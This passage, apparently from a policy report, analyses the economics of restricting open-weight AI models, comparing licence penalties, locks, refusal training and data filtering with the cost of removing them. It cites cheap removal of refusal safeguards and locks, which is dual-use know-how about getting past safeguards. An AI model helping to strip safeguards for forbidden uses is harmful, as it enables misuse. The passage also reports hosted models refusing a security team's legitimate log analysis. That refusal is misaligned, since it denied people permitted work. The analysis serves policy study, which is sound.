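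For a legal penalty, p in the deterrence condition must therefore include the chances that the owner sues and wins, as well as the chance of detection. Suppose an owner has a 50% chance of discovering a violation, sues in one out of five of those cases, and wins 40% of its lawsuits. The chance of a successful claim is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4%. A $400,000 loss then adds only $16,000 to the expected penalty, plus the expected cost of defending a lawsuit. With an OML deposit, the loss follows much more directly from detection.

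Licence violations are hard to detect outside a system like OML. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and about 79,000 of those (12.1%) had one that restricts how people may use the model. The researchers call tools for tracking whether users obey these terms "severely lacking". Software can scan a company's code for a licensed component but may not reveal how the company uses that component. They mention fingerprints and watermarks in a model's outputs as possible aids.

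Audits of licence paperwork suggest that many people neglect even simple obligations. Yuskeselieva cites a February 2026 study of Hugging Face and GitHub by Jewitt and colleagues. It found that 95.8% of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the required licence text, and only 5.75% of applications kept a compliant notice for the model they used. An earlier study by Jewitt and colleagues found that restrictive terms disappeared entirely in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application. A user several steps from the original developer may therefore never see the restrictions. These figures do not measure unpaid fees or forbidden uses, and some of the omissions are probably due to confusion.

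Large companies have more reason to be careful. Cooley advises them to read the licence before they deploy a model and to check the history of any weights they get through an intermediary. A company that follows this advice may pay a fee even when a lawsuit is unlikely, because it has customers and assets to lose. Somebody running a copied model at home has much less to lose and is far harder to find.

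## Comparing the cost of removal with the value of the model

An owner cannot penalise a violator they cannot find, so only the removal cost can deter that person. The table compares this cost across the restrictions described so far. Dollar figures are for rented computing unless otherwise noted.

| Restriction | What the owner controls | What removal needs | Known cost | One-off or repeated | What the tests left out |
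|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OML format | Every answer, through a paid token | Reverse-engineering, or a model trained on paid answers | No published figure | One-off | Attacks on a complete OML system |
| Key or password lock | Use without the key | A few good examples and a short training run | 50 labelled digits for a small classifier; often one good answer for a language model | One-off | Language-model locks built to resist fine-tuning |
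| DLR-Lock | Fine-tuning for any purpose | Extra computing | 6.4 to 109 times an ordinary run, or at least 50 runs to recover an unlocked model | Repeated for each run; recovery is one-off | Weight rescaling; recovery of only some layers; models above 8 billion parameters |
| Refusal training | Forbidden uses | A few dozen examples and a short training run | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model | One-off | The researchers' time and skill |
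| Refusal training with a tamper-resistance defence | Forbidden uses | A longer or more varied attack | Probably tens of dollars, estimated from training steps | One-off | A full bill that includes failed attempts |
| Filtered training data | Knowledge of one subject | Text about that subject | $25 to $170, estimated; scarce text may cost tens of thousands more | One-off for each subject | The cost of collecting the text |
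| Fingerprints and a deposit | A host's unreported use | Nothing, since the model runs without permission | Close to zero, plus the risk to the deposit | Each probe brings a new risk | Deliberate attempts to erase fingerprints; private use |

These costs are hard to rank because researchers tested models of very different sizes. DLR-Lock has the largest cost multiples, but they come from a model with only 600 million parameters. Sakamoto and colleagues report that one training step took 0.22 seconds on the original and 5.33 seconds on the locked version without optimised software. A run of 5,000 steps therefore took about 18 minutes on the original and 7.4 hours on the locked version. At $4 an hour for an H100 processor, those runs would cost $1.23 and about $30. Recovering an unlocked model would take 50 times the computing of the run on the original and cost roughly $60.

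Most of the removals in the table need to be done only once. After someone strips the refusals from a model or restores its missing knowledge, other people can run the resulting file without repeating the work, so deterrence depends on the cost per user.

### When users share one unlocked copy

For a single user, the condition for deterrence was that the removal cost R plus the expected penalty p × L must exceed V − B, the gain over the best lawful option. Suppose now that m users split the removal cost equally and each separately risks the penalty. Removal does not pay for any of them when

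R/m + p × L > V − B

Sharing an unlocked model lowers the removal cost per user but not the model's value to each user. A removal cost of $10,000 split among a hundred users deters them no more than a cost of $100 would deter one. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that this applies to their own lock, since their locking factor κ compares single adaptations and, as they note, one user could recover an unlocked model and distribute it to the others.

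Let R be the cost of removing the lock, and let G be what a given user would gain from an unlocked copy, minus the expected penalty. If users act separately, R has to exceed the largest single G to deter them all. Otherwise one user will unlock the model without needing the others to share the cost, and if that user publishes the result, everyone else gets it free. If all the users cooperate, R has to exceed the sum of their gains.

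The person most motivated to remove the restrictions may not be a customer. Some people who publish models with the safeguards removed may do it out of principle or for reputation, and what they gain does not depend on the licence fee.

### An illustration with a $20,000 fee

All figures in this example except the two values of κ are invented. An owner publishes a restricted model and sells an unrestricted version for $20,000. A $200 fine-tuning run removes the restriction. Buying the unrestricted version is each user's best lawful option, so a user who removes the restriction saves $20,000 minus the cost of removal. The owner then adds DLR-Lock, which multiplies the cost of the run by κ. The table shows what each user saves if there is no risk of a penalty.

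| Locking factor | Removal cost | Saving for one user | Saving for each of two | Saving for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lock) | $200 | $19,800 | $19,900 | $19,980 |
| 6.4 | $1,280 | $18,720 | $19,360 | $19,872 |
| 109 | $21,800 | −$1,800 | $9,100 | $17,820 |

A lock with a κ of 6.4 hardly affects the decision. A lock with a κ of 109 deters a single user, but two users who split the cost of removal pay $10,900 each instead of the $20,000 fee. Because the fee is 100 times the cost of the ordinary run, κ would have to exceed 100 × m to deter a group of m users.

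Even the single user may have a cheaper option. Recovering an unlocked model takes at least 50 times the computing of an ordinary run, or $10,000 here. Running the locked model to collect its outputs would add about $4,000. One ordinary run, at $200, would then remove the restriction, bringing the total to about $14,200. A user who wants the original quality would probably have to pay more.

Users who want different adaptations can share the recovered model and each fine-tune their own copy. This would cost each user $1,600 if ten shared the model and $340 if a hundred did.

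An owner can try to deter removal with a penalty. Without the lock, one user saves $19,800 by removing the restriction. If the owner has a 10% chance of catching that user, the penalty must reach $198,000, almost ten times the fee. At the 4% chance of a successful claim in the earlier invented lawsuit, it must reach $495,000. Sharing the removal cost makes little difference because it is only $200. If two users split it, the penalty required at a 10% chance rises to $199,000. A US court would probably not enforce an agreed penalty so far above the owner's loss.

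### What happened to copy protection

Music, film and software companies met the same problem when their customers began to share files. In 2002, four Microsoft employees, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, analysed the networks through which people copy files for one another. They made three assumptions:

- Some users will always be able to get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, because experts will break the protection or the work will leak before anyone protects it.
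- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people.

It follows that one successful break can supply everyone. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

People can share the method for removing a restriction as well as the unlocked file. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if the knowledge gained by breaking it on one machine also breaks it on others. DVD encryption was weak in this sense, and the code for removing it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law prohibited such tools. Unlocked AI model weights can be shared like the leaked film, but a published unlocking tool, like the DVD code, would also remove the same restriction from other models, perhaps including the owner's next one.

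Biddle and colleagues concluded that even weak protection would be highly effective if users belonged to small, isolated groups, although sophisticated protection would fail if copies reached every interested user instantly. Popular works spread most easily because someone looking for a copy has to ask only a few people to find one. A popular general assistant is therefore likely to circulate in unlocked form soon after its release, while a model for reading an unusual kind of medical scan, with 20 hospitals as customers, might never do so.

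Large models are also harder to use than songs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors for running Kimi K3. Many people who can download the model therefore cannot run it. This limits sharing between individuals, though a hosting company could run one unlocked copy for thousands of people. The owner could find such a company more easily than individuals sharing copies.

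Protection can also drive away honest customers. Biddle and colleagues note that a protected song is less useful than a copied one, so a seller may earn more by leaving it unprotected and competing on convenience and low cost. Programs that required a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer, lost sales to unprotected programs and to their own cracked versions. A customer who gets slower answers because of DLR-Lock, or has to wait for a permission token, has a similar reason to look elsewhere.

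### Why a group of paying customers would gain by removal

Better locks would not fully solve the problem, because the price of a model and the cost of replacing it are linked. Suppose that n customers each pay a fee F over the life of the model. Let D be what the owner spent on making it, and E what an outsider would have to spend on making an equivalent. If the fees have to repay the owner's costs, then

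n × F ≥ D

Nobody will pay much more to unlock the model than to make an equivalent one, so at best

R ≤ E

If an equivalent costs no more than the original did, E ≤ D, and the three statements together give

R ≤ E ≤ D ≤ n × F

All the customers together would therefore pay no more for removal than they pay in fees. They would pay less if the owner makes a profit or if the lock falls short of the ceiling. They do not all have to take part, because any group of more than R/F customers gains.

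Suppose a model cost $10 million to make, an equivalent would cost the same, and 1,000 customers pay $20,000 each. Even if the lock were perfect, 501 customers could save money by making their own model together. If unlocking the model costs $1 million, 51 customers could save money by splitting that cost. If it costs $14,200, the cost of recovery in the previous example, a single customer could save money by unlocking it.

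Besides the model file, a customer's fee may pay for updates, technical support or protection against lawsuits, none of which comes with an unlocked copy. The customer would therefore compare the cost of removal with only the part of the fee that pays for the model.

### Where the argument can fail

**Scarce data.** An owner may have training data that nobody else can buy, such as a hospital group's patient records. E can then be far larger than D, which raises the ceiling on removal cost. Scarce data raises the actual removal cost mainly when the published weights lack the knowledge, for example because the data was filtered out before training. If the model has already learned from the records, someone who removes a key lock gets the benefit without seeing them.

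**An owner with lower costs.** A company that already has processors, staff and a larger model to distil from can produce a new model more cheaply than its customers could. Suppose the model costs the owner $2 million and would cost an outsider $10 million. With 150 customers paying $20,000 each, the owner collects $3 million and makes a profit. If those customers pooled their money to make an equivalent, each would pay about $66,700, so a lock with a removal cost close to the ceiling would deter even the whole group. The same may be true if the owner earns most of its money elsewhere, for example from cloud computing, and does not need the fees to cover D. But few of the locks with a measured removal cost come close to this ceiling on a valuable model.

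**Coordination.** Five hundred companies would have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust whoever did the work, and each would prefer the others to pay. Biddle and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of members of the file-sharing network Gnutella supplied most of the files, while many others only downloaded. Such free riding is a serious obstacle to raising $10 million, but not to sharing the result of a $200 fine-tuning run, which a single volunteer can pay for.

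Users can split the cost of removal, but each still faces a separate penalty. A large group is also hard to keep secret. If each of 500 members had an independent 1% chance of exposing the scheme, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one would do so. The risk of exposure and penalties could deter companies, which mostly try to stay within the law, as Biddle and colleagues observe, but it would do little to deter individuals who download a copy from an anonymous stranger.

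### What substitutes leave to gain

A lock does not have to deter a customer who can get a similar model elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap on an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

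Suppose that a developer published a locked copy of a model as good as the best closed ones. At release, a customer would gain $10,000 a month by using it in place of the best free substitute. If this advantage fell steadily to zero over four months, it would be worth

$10,000 × 4 / 2 = $20,000

in total. A customer would never pay more than that for permission, or spend more than that on removal. Delay would also be expensive. A customer who took two months to unlock the model would miss the most valuable half of the period, and the remaining advantage would be worth only $5,000. A lock that experts eventually break could therefore still deter most customers if breaking it took several months. Refusal training and password locks do not provide anything like that delay.

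Open models may be more than four months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the gap were eight months, the advantage in the example would be worth $40,000. The analysis also warns that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, but cautions that the index uses simple test setups without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

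The lag also varies with the task. Commey cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A customer needs a substitute for a particular job, and an average over many tests may be a poor guide to the lag for that job.

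Substitutes can also be cheaper to run. Commey cites the Institute's estimates that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These price differences raise B for a customer with a lot of routine work, even if the substitute is somewhat less capable.

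A good substitute reduces the gain from removal, but it also reduces the highest fee the owner can charge, which limits the benefit to the owner. Some open-weight models also have restrictive licences, so a company that switches to one might still owe a fee to that model's owner.

For forbidden uses, the relevant comparison is marginal risk, the extra harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as a web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this term in its review of past research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, scams and bioweapons, and found that most studies had not measured marginal risk clearly. Without such measurements, nobody can say how much an unrestricted model is worth to someone who wants to misuse it. The models available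 in early 2024 were also far weaker than today's, so researchers have to repeat the comparison for each new generation.

### How the ceiling falls after release

The cost of making an equivalent model also falls as processors improve. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hardware costs decline by about 30% a year. If the cost of making a model fell at the same rate, a $10 million model would cost $3.4 million to replace after three years. If the owner still charged new customers $20,000 each, the fees from 172 of them would then cover the replacement cost, down from 500.

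This rate is only a rough guide. Staff and data may not get cheaper, while better training methods could make the total cost fall faster. Prices have fallen most steeply for running models. The same paper cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024, and notes that training costs have not fallen in the same way. Cheaper model outputs can still reduce the cost of removal, because people can use them as training data to distil or unlock a model.

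Companies that sell protected films can often update their customers' players after somebody breaks the protection, as Biddle and colleagues describe. The owner of an open-weight model cannot strengthen the protection on copies that people have already downloaded, so that protection has to withstand whatever attacks become available while removing it is still worthwhile.

For a leading model, that period may be too short for hardware prices to matter much. If costs fall by 30% a year, they fall by about 11% in four months, and by then a free substitute may have caught up. Falling costs matter more for specialised models that have no close substitute and stay useful for years.

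### Casual and determined users

A restriction that fails against some people can still be worth having if it stops others. Commey's economic model distinguishes opportunistic users, who misuse a model only if it is easy, from sophisticated ones, who can strip out its safeguards. The model compares the welfare of society under several release policies, two of which publish the same weights with and without default safeguards. Publishing with safeguards is better when

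(δ × m − β × f × d + b₁ − b₀) / ρ + I₀ − I₁ > 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter.
- d is the capability that defenders, such as security teams, get from the model. The safeguards obstruct a share f of it, and β is the harm that each unit prevents.
- b₁ and b₀ are the other yearly benefits of release with and without safeguards.
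- I₁ and I₀ are the one-off losses that arise in each case because nobody can recall the copies.
- ρ is the discount rate, and dividing by it turns a steady yearly amount into a present value.

Commey leaves out harm by sophisticated users, on the assumption that they get the same capability with or without the safeguards. The safeguards must therefore do enough good among casual users to outweigh the trouble they cause everyone else.

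In Commey's illustrative figures, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and obstruct 13% of defensive work. Commey gives no value for β, so this report uses 1. The left side is then about 0.51 in arbitrary units, which means the safeguards are worth having. They would not be if they deterred less than about a third of opportunistic misuse. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions in a more complicated version with four release policies. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, and publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities and depend strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

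The condition makes the simplifying assumptions that harm rises in direct proportion to capability and that both versions reach the same defenders, and none of its values are measured. Commey also treats δ as fixed, although it depends on what sophisticated users do with their unlocked copies. If a share s of the people whom the safeguards would have deterred find an unlocked copy, δ falls to δ × (1 − s). With the figures above, the safeguards stop being worthwhile when s exceeds about 46%.

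Nobody seems to have measured s. Commey says researchers still need to measure how many attackers depend on easy public access and how much harm they would do. Model repositories could lower s by making unlocked copies harder to find. Biddle and colleagues report that legal threats quickly drove early collections of music files off mainstream websites. The copying then moved to peer-to-peer networks, but looking there takes somewhat more determination.

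Restrictions also obstruct legitimate users. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the job with a copy of GLM 5.2 on its own machines. This is the kind of obstruction that f represents, though we cannot tell from one case how often it happens.

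Some determined users have far greater resources than a company avoiding a fee. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. A state could easily pay any of the removal costs in the table, and a US civil court is unlikely to deter it.

Partial deterrence can also make sense for an owner who wants to collect fees. In the example with the $20,000 fee, applying DLR-Lock would cost the owner about $8,400, based on the ratio of locking to recovery costs that Sakamoto and colleagues measured, and one additional sale would cover that. Losing customers because of the lock could cost much more. If 10 out of 1,000 left because they found the locked model too slow, the owner would lose $200,000, and ten people who had been avoiding the fee would have to start paying it to make up the loss.
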